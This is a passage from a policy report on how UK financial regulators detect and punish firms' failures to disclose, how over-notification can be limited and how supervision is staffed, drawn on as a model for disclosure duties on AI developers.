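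## Detecting and punishing failures to disclose

Regulators have learned of breaches of the open-ended duty from public events, from firms that eventually admitted them and from their own checks. The Bank of London, which the PRA fined in March 2026, misled its supervisors for more than a year, even though they were already worried about the bank.

### The Bank of London's missing capital

The PRA authorised the Bank of London with restrictions in October 2021. This stage, called mobilisation, gives a new bank time to hire staff and build its systems. To leave it, the bank had to hold £38 million of capital, fully paid in by shareholders and able to absorb losses immediately. On 5 January 2023 the PRA agreed to lift the restrictions once it had seen a bank statement and other proof of the money.

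According to the PRA's final notice, a senior executive told the PRA on 20 January that £20.5 million had passed from the parent company to the bank. The attached bank statement came from the client account of the bank's lawyers, who were holding the money for investors until the fundraising was complete. A senior manager had also forged documents, including one showing £10 million from an investor called GP S.A.R.L. and another showing a £1 million payment to cover January's losses. The PRA lifted the restrictions on 3 February. The £20.5 million reached the bank on 28 February, a different investor paid the parent £10 million on 29 March, and the £1 million never arrived.

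Executives knew in February that the bank lacked the money. They told each other that it was in "self-imposed mobilisation" until its launch, and so did not report the shortfall. The PRA called this a deliberate attempt to justify not being open.

In September 2023, supervisors who were worried about the bank's finances asked for a full history of its capital, with verified data. The staff who prepared it looked up what the bank had told the PRA in January and mostly repeated that account, although they admitted that the £1 million had not arrived. The correct dates were on the public register at Companies House, where the bank and its parent had filed them at the time, but supervisors apparently did not compare the register with what the bank had told them before the investigation.

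Two inconsistent documents finally exposed part of the problem. On 1 March 2024 the group reported that it had received £6 million of new capital in February, but a return filed three weeks later showed the same money arriving by the end of March. Supervisors asked for an explanation, then for proof of payment, and kept asking. The money had arrived in two halves, on 2 and 19 April. On 1 May the PRA wrote that it could not "place reliance and trust" on what the firm told it.

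Supervisors still did not know how serious the problems were. In mid-January 2024 the bank had about £1 million of its own cash available, enough for seven days but not for that month's payroll. Finance staff freed another £3.3 million, which would last until 1 May. Executives then began daily calls about the group's cash under the name Project Rainbow, and required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. In one email, the project was described as "NOT about solvency assessment". The parent company was technically insolvent at the time, and the bank had lent it the equivalent of more than half the bank's core capital, when the limit was 25%. The PRA learned of Project Rainbow only when its investigators read the emails.

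The PRA found that the bank had broken twelve rules, including Fundamental Rule 1, on integrity, which the PRA had never before enforced against a firm (PRA (2026)). The PRA listed ten failings under Fundamental Rule 7, four about the capital in 2023 and six about the shortage of cash and the parent's possible insolvency in 2024.

Other rules would have covered the forgeries even if there had been no open-ended duty. Fundamental Rule 7 mattered more for Project Rainbow, where the bank said nothing, although a list of triggers that included "the firm may run out of cash" could have covered that too. Neither open-ended nor specific rules get information from executives who have decided to lie. Supervisors got it by checking, and could have found some of it in a public register a year earlier.

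### How the regulators found out

The table compares the Bank of London with firms from earlier sections and with HDI Global, the UK branch of a German insurer. The PRA fined HDI Global in July 2026 for inaccurate data about how much the UK's compensation scheme might have to pay HDI Global's customers. Figures in brackets are penalties before the final reduction. That reduction was for financial hardship in the Bank of London's case and for settlement in all the others.

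| Firm and year of fine | What went unreported | Delay | How the regulator found out | Failings besides the silence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs International, 2010 | A US regulator's notice to an approved employee | Over 6 months | The US regulator sued, and the firm then told the FSA | Weak controls | £17.5 million (£25 million) |
| Prudential, 2013 | A $35.5 billion takeover bid | 16 days | The press reported a rumour, and the firm then called | None of note | £30 million |
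| Two Mitsubishi UFJ firms, 2017 | Settlement talks in New York | About 12 weeks | The bank called 48 minutes after the New York announcement | Poor communication between Tokyo and London | £26.8 million (£38.3 million) |
| Standard Chartered, 2021 | A suspected $10 billion error in its returns | 4 months | The bank reported it after a review | Weak controls | £46.55 million (£66.5 million) |
| Bank of London, 2026 | Missing capital, then a shortage of cash | Over a year | Supervisors' questions, then emails read by investigators | Lack of integrity, too little capital, false returns | £2 million (£12 million) |
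| HDI Global, 2026 | Its returns, and its corrections to them, were wrong | 16 days | The firm raised it at a scheduled meeting | Lack of care, weak controls | £4.2 million (£5.95 million) |

In the first three cases, the news was already public or about to become public. The same was true of Kristo Käärmann's tax penalty and of Carlos Fuenmayor's frozen accounts, which the FCA discovered through the media. In all five cases, an outsider, such as a foreign regulator or a tax authority, could reveal the matter without the firm's consent.

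The other three matters were internal, and outsiders were unlikely to reveal them. Standard Chartered and HDI Global came forward, as HSBC Bank did over its depositor records, and the PRA caught the Bank of London by comparing documents. The FCA caught Infinox, a trading firm, in a similar way. According to CMS's *FCA: Final Notice: Infinox Capital Limited*, a third-party review had shown Infinox that it had failed to submit 46,053 transaction reports. Infinox did not tell the FCA, which found the gap in its own data.

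If an AI developer changed how it does its research, an employee might leak the change, but no foreign regulator would announce it and no company register would record it. A government would therefore be less likely to detect a developer's failure to disclose than the published British cases suggest, unless it could inspect internal records or compare them with an independent source.

Forensic methods help only once a regulator suspects something and starts investigating. In 2025 the FCA fined Jean-Noel Alba, a company director, just over £1 million and banned him for giving it false and misleading information. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a Nutshell* on his case reports that the FCA read his committee's WhatsApp chats and asked for original files, whose metadata can show when a document was created.

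### Silence and weak controls

Regulators usually punish a failure to disclose together with poor organisation, partly because weak controls are easier to prove, as they were in the Goldman case. The main exception is Prudential, whose board decided to delay disclosure.

Regulators sometimes punish a firm's weak controls but not its failure to disclose. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Notice in a Nutshell* on the case, HDI Global had realised by 9 October 2023 that its earlier figures, and its attempts to correct them, were wrong, but it did not tell the PRA until a meeting on 25 October. It had reported £20 million when the correct figure was £196 million. The PRA still charged it only with a lack of care and poor organisation, under Fundamental Rules 2 and 6. Infinox was similarly fined for its missing reports, not for failing to tell the regulator about them. A count of cases brought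 under Principle 11 or Fundamental Rule 7 therefore leaves out some failures to disclose that the regulators knew about.

Most firms in the notices are careless rather than dishonest, but the notices probably underrepresent firms that stay silent deliberately. Careless firms tend to leave records of their mistakes and eventually report them, which dishonest firms try to avoid.

### Whether small firms get off lightly

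Large firms have paid far larger fines, but they can afford them more easily. Standard Chartered's £46.55 million fine was well under 1% of its group's operating income. The Bank of London's £2 million fine was more than half its 2023 revenue, and the £12 million the PRA thought it deserved was more than three times that revenue.

At very small firms, the penalties may fall mainly on individuals. In 2019 a man disqualified from running companies took control of Vector Wealth, a dormant FCA-authorised firm. He planned for his company to buy 95% of the shares, but disclosed a holding of only 19.9% at Companies House and left the rest to be transferred by an undated form. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026) reports that the FCA fined the former chief executive £269,333 and banned him for acting as a paid front man. The FCA estimated that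 investors had lost £4 million.

The 19.9% figure also shows a weakness of enumerated triggers. Anyone who knows the threshold can arrange a transaction to fall just below it, a problem that an open-ended duty avoids by not setting a threshold. The law firm warns that the FCA will look closely at such arrangements.

### How the regulators set a fine

The FCA and the PRA both calculate fines in the five steps that the PRA followed for Standard Chartered. HDI Global's fine is a simple example. The PRA set £7 million for seriousness, as Linklaters' *PRA fines HDI Global SE and provides key insight into its expectations* explains, and took off 15% for cooperation and other factors:

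£7 million × 0.85 = £5.95 million

The firm then received the standard 30% discount for settling early:

£5.95 million × 0.70 = £4.165 million

The FCA's settlement discount does not apply to any part of a fine that removes profit from the breach, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Otherwise a firm that settled would keep 30% of that profit.

The Bank of London's fine was harder to calculate because the PRA had changed its policy during the breach. Under the old policy, the figure for seriousness was normally a percentage of revenue. The PRA chose 30% of the bank's £3.7 million, which gave £1.1 million. The new policy, in force since 30 January 2024, uses a table based on the firm's size and the seriousness of its conduct, which gave £20 million. The PRA weighted the two figures by the number of days each policy had applied, which produced £3.4 million. It added 20% because the bank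 had at first cooperated poorly and the misconduct had come to light only through "supervisory probing". It then raised the total from £4.1 million to £12 million for deterrence, an increase so large that the earlier arithmetic hardly mattered, and finally cut it to £2 million because the bank could not afford more.

The new table sets much higher penalties for firms with little revenue that fail to disclose. The penalty for a breach of the same kind that took place entirely after January 2024 would start at £20 million. The new policy also treats a failure to be open with the regulator as Level 3 in seriousness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

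### The Early Account Scheme

The 2024 policy also introduced the Early Account Scheme, under which a firm or individual under investigation can earn a discount of up to 50%. David Chaplin, head of enforcement at the Bank of England, explained the conditions in a June 2026 speech. The firm must produce a full account of what happened, normally within six months, and a senior manager must vouch for it. The firm must have stopped the conduct and repaired the damage. It must also admit that it broke the rules, well before the PRA proposes a settlement.

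U K Insurance, part of Direct Line, was the first firm to receive the full 50% discount. It had overstated its solvency by almost £100 million, according to Linklaters' *PRA issues its first fine using the Early Account Scheme*, and the PRA cut its fine from £21.25 million to £10.625 million in March 2026. HDI Global, the second firm to join the scheme, gave an account that the PRA called "fulsome and candid", but it admitted facts and not breaches, so it received the ordinary 30% discount. A 50% discount would have saved it another £1.19 million.

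Chaplin reported that firms were admitting breaches months or even years earlier, and that investigations were becoming faster. Those are real benefits, but the scheme rewards openness after an investigation has begun. U K Insurance's managers had told the PRA about the error themselves (Financial Reporter's *PRA fines insurer £10.6m over balance sheet error*), but Chaplin did not list self-reporting among the scheme's conditions. A firm that hid a problem until supervisors found it might still qualify, though the PRA decides which cases are suitable.

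Suppose that telling the regulator about a problem would cost a firm £3 million, and that the fine for hiding it would be £10 million before any discount, ignoring any penalty for the problem itself. With a 30% discount, a firm that is caught pays £7 million, so a firm that cares only about money will stay silent unless it thinks the chance of being caught is above 43%. With a 50% discount, it pays £5 million and the threshold rises to 60%. The PRA could avoid weakening the incentive to disclose by reserving the largest discounts for firms that reported the problem before anyone asked. Fines are also not the only consequence of being caught. The Bank of London has new owners, who have replaced most of its senior managers.

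Regulators sometimes go further than a discount. In 2026 the FCA decided not to fine Sapia Partners, a firm that had failed to protect clients' money, because of its "exemplary cooperation" and its agreement to pay clients more than £19 million (FCA's *Sapia agrees to pay more than £19m to WealthTek clients* (2026)). The fine would otherwise have been £7.4 million, according to Mondaq's *Doing The Right Thing?*

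### The FCA's proposed changes

In June 2026 the FCA began consulting on its penalty policy, whose main thresholds date from 2010. Its *CP26/19* (2026) proposed raising the minimum fine for individuals in the most serious cases of market abuse from £100,000 to £150,000, and clarifying how the FCA may deter wealthier individuals, which could include founders on small salaries. Linklaters' *FCA to update penalty policy concerning individuals* called the proposals "relatively minor". Individuals paid only £7.3 million of the FCA's £186.4 million in penalties in 2024/25, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA signals tougher approach to individual fines in enforcement shake up*.

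Some challenges to fines succeed in part. In 2026 the Upper Tribunal agreed with the FCA that Banque Havilland had acted without integrity, but cut the bank's fine from £10 million to £4 million (Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Banque Havilland*). By contrast, firms have settled all 21 cases in which the PRA found they had broken its rules. Chaplin attributes this to firms recognising their failings. Because these cases settled, no tribunal has tested the PRA's reading of Fundamental Rule 7 against a firm.

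### What the notices leave out

Published cases don't show how often the open-ended duty works, because they leave out both the problems that firms reported promptly and those they hid successfully. Six fines could represent most of the serious failures to disclose since 2010 or a small fraction of them.

Enforcement figures don't settle the question either. The PRA supervises about 1,300 firms, so 21 cases since 2013 is very few, and those cases aren't limited to failures to disclose. The Bank of England had nine open investigations at the end of 2025, down from 23 at the end of 2022. The fall could mean that firms are behaving better, cases are finishing sooner or the regulator is opening fewer. A count of notifications would measure how much firms report, not how much they withhold.

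Random checks would give better evidence. A regulator could choose firms at random, read a sample of their internal emails and committee papers, and count the matters they should have reported but did not, much as the PRA's outside reviews looked for careless returns. This would be intrusive and expensive, and firms would object to supervisors reading their correspondence without any suspicion of wrongdoing. But it would let the regulator estimate the share of reportable matters that firms fail to disclose.

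## Limiting defensive over-notification

Regulators fine firms for staying silent but rarely for reporting too much, so firms have a reason to report trivial or doubtful matters to avoid blame. This over-notification takes up the regulator's time. It can also make each report less informative, because a firm that reports everything no longer shows which matters are important.

Anti-money-laundering law is a close parallel. American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, but criminals soon learned to split large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious. The authorities deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it.

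### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how such a duty can go wrong:

1. A customer makes a transfer, which may or may not be money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to check the transfer. The check gives a warning or an all-clear, and is sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is.
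4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. These figures are invented, but the calculations follow Takáts's formulas. Checking a transfer costs £10, and so does reporting it. The check is right 90% of the time, so it flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the honest ones. Half of the flagged transfers are laundering, compared with 10 of the 820 unflagged ones, or 1.2%.

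Each proven case is worth £10,000 to society. Investigating hard enough to have a probability *I* of finding the truth costs £5,000 × *I*². If a transfer has a probability *q* of being laundering, the government chooses *I* to maximise

£10,000 × *q* × *I* − £5,000 × *I*²

which gives *I* = *q*. If the bank reports only transfers with warnings, the government has a 50% chance of uncovering the truth about each of those, and a 1.2% chance for the rest.

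The bank must then decide whether to report an all-clear. If it stays silent, its expected fine is the full fine multiplied by the chance that the transfer is laundering (1.2%) and the chance that the government proves it (also 1.2%). With a fine of £50,000, the expected fine is about £7.40, less than the £10 cost of a report, so the bank stays silent. With a fine of £100,000, it is about £14.90, so the bank reports every transfer.

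| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Cases proved | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither checks nor reports | 0 | – | 10 | £50,000 |
| £50,000 | Reports transfers with warnings | 180 | 50% | 45 | £214,000 |
| £100,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | £30,000 |

The net benefit is the value of the proven cases minus the cost of checking, reporting and investigating. At the highest fine, the government learns nothing from the reports and proves no more cases than it would without them. Society is worse off than with no fine, because the bank has still paid for the checks and reports.

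Takáts proposed lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a £10 fee would raise the cost of a report to £20, and the bank would stop reporting all-clears even with a fine of £100,000. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would then investigate unreported transfers harder. A bank that failed to report would be more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine would be enough to make it report.

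### What happened to the reports

Takáts thought American experience fitted his model. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, increased its fines for failing to file from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". The complaint is better evidence than the decline in prosecutions, which could have had other causes, such as prosecutors' new priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

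Pressure on banks does not always make their reports worse. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting up to a point that the Italian banks may not have reached.

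American banks and other firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN's penalties in 2025 exceeded $1.3 billion. A precise reporting trigger can produce even more reports. Firms filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions in 2025.

Investigators do use these reports. In 2025, about 12% of the US tax authority's new criminal investigations began with a report filed under the same law, usually a suspicious activity report. Reports that nobody reads on arrival can still be useful, because an investigator can search them for a name years later. But someone has to read and understand a notification about a new kind of problem while there is still time to act.

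In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the American banking regulators responded to the volume of reports by clarifying what firms do not have to do. A Treasury official said that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". The clarification confirmed that firms do not have to document a decision not to file, and NCUA (2025), the regulator of American credit unions, published the same answer. If banks had to document each of these decisions, filing a report would often be easier.

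British banks have stronger reasons to file reports. Individual staff can be criminally liable for failing to report suspected money laundering, and the legal threshold for suspicion is low. The Law Commission (2019), which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, explained that a person "suspects" laundering if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it. A report can also protect the bank. If it asks the authorities for consent to make a suspicious payment and they do not refuse, it cannot be prosecuted for laundering over that payment.

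UK firms sent a record 470,000 suspicious activity reports in 2018–19, according to the Law Gazette. The total reached about 901,000 in 2021–22 (The Paypers, *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*) and was 866,616 in 2024–25 (National Crime Agency, *SARs Annual Report Annexes*). More than four-fifths of the 2024–25 reports came from banking.

The Law Commission found that 15% of a sample of suspicious activity reports did not meet even the low test for suspicion. The Commission attributed low-quality reports partly to confusion about the rules and fear of prosecution, according to Mondaq's *Money Laundering and the Future of SARs*. Solicitors complained that they had to report matters such as breaches of planning law during large commercial deals. Legal Futures' *Law Commission rejects lawyers’ plea to narrow AML reporting* says the Commission agreed that the law's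 breadth contributed to poor reports but rejected calls to narrow it. The Commission instead recommended a standard form, guidance on key concepts and an advisory board (Law Commission's *New guidance needed to improve anti-money laundering regime*).

Even so, the reports have been valuable in aggregate. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* found that they helped the authorities deny suspects £230.4 million of assets in the year ending 2023, 36% of the total. British reporting therefore seems wasteful but still useful, a milder result than the extreme case in Takáts's model.

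### Does this happen under Principle 11?

A firm that makes a notification under Principle 11 is usually reporting on itself and may face awkward questions, extra checks or a fine, whereas a bank that reports a customer risks little. Like Takáts's reporting fee, this burden should discourage needless reports. It discourages reports of trivial matters less, because supervisors are unlikely to pursue them. It also has less effect on a senior manager who fears personal liability, because the company bears most of the consequences of a report.

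Measuring over-notification under Principle 11 would require sampling notifications and counting those that supervisors did not need. Statements by firms and regulators are only indirect evidence, and they are mixed. Stephenson Harwood advises erring on the side of disclosure, which would tend to produce extra reports, while Mills & Reeve describes a wariness of false alarms, which would tend to prevent them. The FCA has complained that firms report incidents late, but that does not rule out over-notification, because a firm could report trivial matters promptly and serious ones late.

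Takáts's remedies would suit Principle 11 badly. A fee would further discourage firms from reporting their own problems, which they already have strong reasons not to do, and lower fines would make it more tempting to hide an internal problem that outsiders are unlikely to discover. It makes more sense to let firms state how serious and certain a matter is, which he assumes a report cannot convey. Supervisors can quickly set aside a notification that explains why the matter is probably harmless.

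An open-ended duty on AI developers would apply to only a handful of companies, so it would produce far fewer reports than American financial law, under which about 335,000 firms and other filers report to FinCEN. But those developers could still bury an important change in how they do research under weekly accounts of odd experimental results.

### New thresholds for operational incidents

UK financial regulators have recently added reporting thresholds alongside firms' open-ended duties to inform them. In December 2024 they consulted on rules for reporting operational incidents, such as IT failures and cyberattacks. The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published final policies on 18 March 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The rules take effect on 18 March 2027.

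According to the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), many firms had previously reported incidents several days after detecting them, and the FCA wanted more consistent data so that it could spot problems affecting many firms. In 2025, over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA involved a third party, such as a supplier. Firms complained about having to report the same incident under different regimes, and about differences between the FCA's and PRA's proposals.

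Firms also feared over-reporting. Of the 65 respondents who commented on the FCA's proposed thresholds, about 43% disagreed with them. Some thought that the wording was broad enough to draw in minor incidents. Under the final rules, an operational incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to outside users or affects their data. A firm must report it to the FCA if it reasonably believes that the incident poses a risk:

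- of causing intolerable harm to consumers, from which they cannot easily recover
- to the safety and soundness of the firm or other market participants
- to the stability or integrity of the market, or to confidence in the UK financial system

The FCA replaced "could cause" in its draft with "poses a risk" in response to the complaint that the wording was too broad. The two phrases mean much the same, so the new requirement of a reasonable belief probably matters more. It protects a firm that made a sensible judgment based on what it knew at the time.

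Some respondents asked for numerical thresholds. The FCA refused because firms differ so much in size and type that the numbers could become too complex. This reason is not entirely convincing, since some of the redress examples the FCA published the same month are percentages, which work for firms of any size. Harm from a failed service may be harder to measure than money owed to customers, but the FCA could have used percentages as examples here too.

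While the mid-sized bank's faulty payments program keeps running, the fault is only a potential event, and these rules do not require firms to report potential events or near misses. If the program stops and 200,000 customers each lose £600, the bank must report an incident. If 500 customers each lose £40 for a day, the harm is probably not intolerable, so no incident report is due.

The thresholds reserve the formal process for serious incidents, but the open-ended duty still applies below them. The FCA says that firms should continue to report lower-impact incidents under Principle 11 through their usual supervisory contacts, and consider reporting near misses in the same way. Under the rules on immediate notice, the bank would still have to warn regulators about the risk to 200,000 customers before anything went wrong.

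### Short forms and reports in stages

About 90% of FCA-regulated firms will use a single short form with ten required questions, and won't have to update it. Larger or more important firms will fill in one form in three stages. In the consultation, firms objected that the first stage would make them guess at causes and repair times. The FCA cut about a fifth of the questions, mostly from that stage, which now asks only for what a firm would reasonably know early on.

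A firm must send the first report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets a threshold. Payment firms have four hours from detection. Firms that report in stages then add significant updates, and complete the form within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 in exceptional cases.

Reporting in stages lets a firm report a problem before it knows the cause. Standard Chartered had no such routine for suspected errors. The FCA also lets firms withdraw a report if the incident turns out not to meet a threshold, and it won't penalise a firm for reporting only once a minor incident has become serious. Both provisions reduce the pressure to report everything at once. Takáts suggested a broader protection, a period in which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good record of reporting.

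### Phone calls and feedback

A firm can explain how worried it is better by phone than on a form. Both open-ended duties allow notice by phone, and the PRA also accepts oral notice given solely under its rule on planned changes and significant control failures. But calls are hard to compare. If two banks each phoned their own supervisor about a fault in the same supplier's software, the supervisors might miss the link, whereas a standard form with a supplier field would make it easy to find. Calls also take up supervisors' time.

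Firms cannot learn which reports are useless unless the regulator tells them. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN published a dozen alerts, advisories and similar papers describing the threats it most wanted to hear about. It also meets banks to exchange information. The FCA plans to share what it learns from incident reports with the industry, and to review the new rules two years after they start.

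Under an open-ended duty, a supervisor can tell a bank that it need not report a certain kind of minor fault again. The supervisor should say exactly which faults are covered and when the bank would need to report them again. The FSA accepted in the Prudential case that it could not fairly punish conduct its guidance allowed, and a bank that relied on a loose remark from its supervisor would probably make the same argument.

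## Staffing the supervisory relationship

A regulator can tell a bank to stop reporting a certain kind of minor fault only if someone on its staff knows the bank. Firms also learn what they must report by talking with supervisors, because it is hard to judge what a regulator "would reasonably expect" to know without hearing its concerns. In its notice to Prudential Assurance, the FSA placed the duty to disclose "in the context of the on-going dialogue and continuous contact" between regulator and firm.

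Prudential Assurance tried to use that dialogue in its defence. Its parent had already bid for AIA in 2009. The firm argued that the FSA had shown little concern about not hearing of that bid and had never asked for earlier notice in future. The FSA replied that it learned the details only in late 2011, and that Prudential had told it in 2009 that it had made no bid. A firm can draw conclusions from its regulator's silence only if the regulator knows about the matter.

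### What the dialogue consists of

The PRA (2023) sorts banks and large investment firms into four categories, according to how much damage they could do to the UK financial system. Category 1 firms could cause very significant disruption by failing or by operating unsafely. A Category 4 firm has almost no capacity to cause disruption on its own, but trouble across a whole group of such firms could be disruptive. The PRA uses a score based on regulatory returns to propose a category, which supervisors then review. It tells each firm its category, which gives the firm a rough idea of how much contact to expect.

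Supervisors of a larger firm meet its staff, talk regularly with its board and individual directors, and inspect particular areas, such as a trading desk. The PRA can also commission a report from a "skilled person", usually a professional services company. A&O Shearman's *New U.K. regulatory landscape* reports that the FCA's use of these reviews rose by 124% in three years.

The PRA pools what it has learned about each firm at a Periodic Summary Meeting, an internal review of the firm's main risks that sets the plan for supervising it. Staff who do not supervise the firm day to day challenge the assessment. Most firms then receive a letter listing the risks that concern the PRA most, and must make a named senior manager responsible for each one. Gerken and Wallis (2026) told the chief executives of banks and building societies to read the general priorities in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*,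 the PRA's yearly letter to them, alongside this individual feedback.

Such a letter can make the open-ended duty much more specific. The mid-sized bank with the faulty payments program could reasonably stay silent about a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying out £20,000 twice. But if its last letter from supervisors had named payment systems as a key risk, silence would be much harder to defend, because the bank would know they were watching for such faults.

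The PRA places each firm at one of five stages according to how close it is to failure, but does not routinely tell firms their stage, partly because the news could destabilise a firm under stress. A firm may therefore underestimate how worried its supervisors are and how much they would want to be told.

### Staff, firms and fees

Firms pay for their own supervision through levies and fees. The table uses figures from the PRA's *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* (2026), Insurance Age's *FCA headcount rises to 5,510* and Simmons & Simmons' *FCA annual work programme 2026/27*. The number of FCA firms is estimated by dividing the total cost of the FCA's redress reforms by the average cost per firm.

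| | PRA | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,254 | About 47,500 |
| Staff | 1,385 budgeted for 2026/27 | 5,510, of whom 1,811 work in supervision, policy and competition |
| Annual budget | £347 million | £788.9 million |
| Budget per firm | About £277,000 | About £16,600 |
| Firms per member of staff | 0.9 | 8.6 |

The averages hide large differences between firms, since a Category 1 bank takes up far more of the PRA's time than a credit union. Many staff at both regulators also write rules, handle applications or maintain computer systems.

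The PRA plans to cut about 9% of its posts in a year, from a budgeted headcount of 1,527 in 2025/26. In January 2026 it announced that Periodic Summary Meetings for larger firms would begin moving from a yearly to a two-year cycle from 1 March, as had already happened for some other firms. The PRA says it will still discuss important matters with firms regularly between reviews. The change will save time, but by the end of a cycle a firm's letter may be nearly two years old. Firms will then have to rely more on other conversations to learn what the PRA expects, and the PRA will have fewer staff to hold them.

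The FCA is moving in the other direction for some firms. It sets a detailed two-year programme for each of its largest firms and wants more of the others to have direct contact points (the FCA's *Supervisory correspondence*), a plan it describes as "expanding dedicated supervisory contacts" (quoted in Brown, *FCA replaces portfolio letters with 'succinct' priorities report*). The FCA (2026) also expects to take on about 60,000 more firms when the government makes it the anti-money-laundering supervisor for lawyers, accountants and company service providers. It will be able to give most of them only limited attention.

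### Firms without a named supervisor

Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7 apply to small firms too, but many have nobody at the regulator who knows them. According to the PRA's *Supervision*, credit unions, small overseas banks and insurers, and mutual insurers contact a general enquiries team. Automated tools check their returns, and the PRA assesses them in large groups each year. It generally looks at an individual firm when a risk materialises, the firm needs permission for something, or the tools flag its figures.

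The FCA made a similar choice about a decade ago. Reichman reported in *FCA cuts back direct firm control in supervision overhaul* that the largest firms would keep an individual supervisor, while most others would join a "flexible portfolio" supervised mainly in response to events.

A small firm therefore has to use published material to infer what the regulator expects. The FCA recently replaced 43 letters to different types of firm with nine sector reports, and it also uses newsletters, speeches and industry meetings. A credit union can learn from these what worries the regulator about credit unions in general, but not which of its own problems matter. The safest course is to write to the enquiries team and include background that a named supervisor would already know, such as the firm's size and any earlier trouble with the same system.

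The test may also give different results for small firms. A software fault at one credit union could not threaten the financial system, but the UK has 352 credit unions, and a fault in a program that 100 of them use might cause real disruption. Only the regulator could see that pattern. The FCA says automation has cut handling time for simpler cases from up to four hours to about six minutes. That will help with routine messages, but a report of something new is harder to sort automatically because it may not resemble anything the system has handled before.

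### Keeping disclosures confidential

Section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects information about anyone's business or other affairs that the regulators receive while doing their job. Their staff, and the experts they appoint, must not pass it on without the consent of both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns. The protection ends if the information lawfully becomes public, and it does not cover summaries that don't identify anyone. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

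Treasury regulations create exceptions, known as gateways, that let the FCA and PRA disclose confidential information when this helps them do their own work, and share it with certain other authorities, including prosecutors and overseas regulators. The regulators rely on this freedom when they publish notices that describe firms' emails and board minutes in detail. A firm can therefore expect the regulator to keep its disclosure from competitors and journalists, but not necessarily from other parts of government.

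The section also stops the public from using freedom of information law to obtain what firms have told their supervisors. This encourages firms to be candid, but makes supervisors harder to judge, because customers and journalists cannot see what supervisors knew or when.

Prudential's directors feared in 2010 that the FSA would leak their bid, even though section 348 was already in force. Firms' trust in such a law probably depends on dealing with the same officials for several years, which a new AI regulator could not offer at first.

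### Banks that failed under close supervision

The strongest objection to relying on dialogue is that British supervisors had plenty of contact with the banks that nearly collapsed in 2008. The FSA supervised Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS under an approach it called "close and continuous", yet the government had to rescue both.

The FSA's 2011 report on RBS found that the regulator had relied too much on assurances from the bank's senior managers and had put too few resources into supervising it. In 2007 RBS led a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO that badly weakened RBS, and the FSA did little to challenge the deal. The FSA evidently learned from this, since it wrote in its notice to Prudential Assurance that some institutions had needed rescuing after "similarly transformative transactions". The PRA and FCA's 2015 report on HBOS similarly found that supervisors had not appreciated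 the full extent of the bank's risks.

These reports leave it unclear whether closeness was to blame. Supervisors who accepted managers' assurances may have been too friendly with them, or may have had too little time and expertise to check. More staff would help with the second problem but might make the first worse.

There is better evidence of deference from New York. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places examiners inside large banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the crisis. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks and were reluctant to voice disagreement. He interviewed staff at only one institution, so his findings cannot show how common the problem was, but they suggest a specific risk when supervisors work alongside the people they supervise.

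The PRA now tries to guard against this by having outsiders review supervisors' judgements and by periodically checking firms' data. It also warns firms not to treat the relationship as a negotiation. These measures did not stop the Bank of London from deceiving its supervisors.

A regulator can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. London Capital & Finance, a small FCA-authorised firm in the flexible portfolio, sold risky "mini-bonds" to the public and collapsed in January 2019 owing more than £230 million. A financial adviser had written to the FCA about the firm in 2015, and members of the public had raised concerns. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively and had mishandled these warnings. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026) is still dealing with complex complaints about mini-bonds.

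Those warnings came from outsiders, so the case is weak evidence about whether firms comply with Principle 11. It does show that unexpected information can go unused when nobody is responsible for understanding the firm it concerns. An open-ended duty alone would not solve that problem.

### Who could listen to AI developers?

No public body supervises AI developers the way the PRA supervises banks, but four kinds of organisation do some of that work. The staff figures for the British and European bodies are from 2025 and may have changed since.

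| | Legal powers over developers | Staff | Access to unreleased models | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | Agreements with developers, the general law of confidence and exemptions from freedom of information law |
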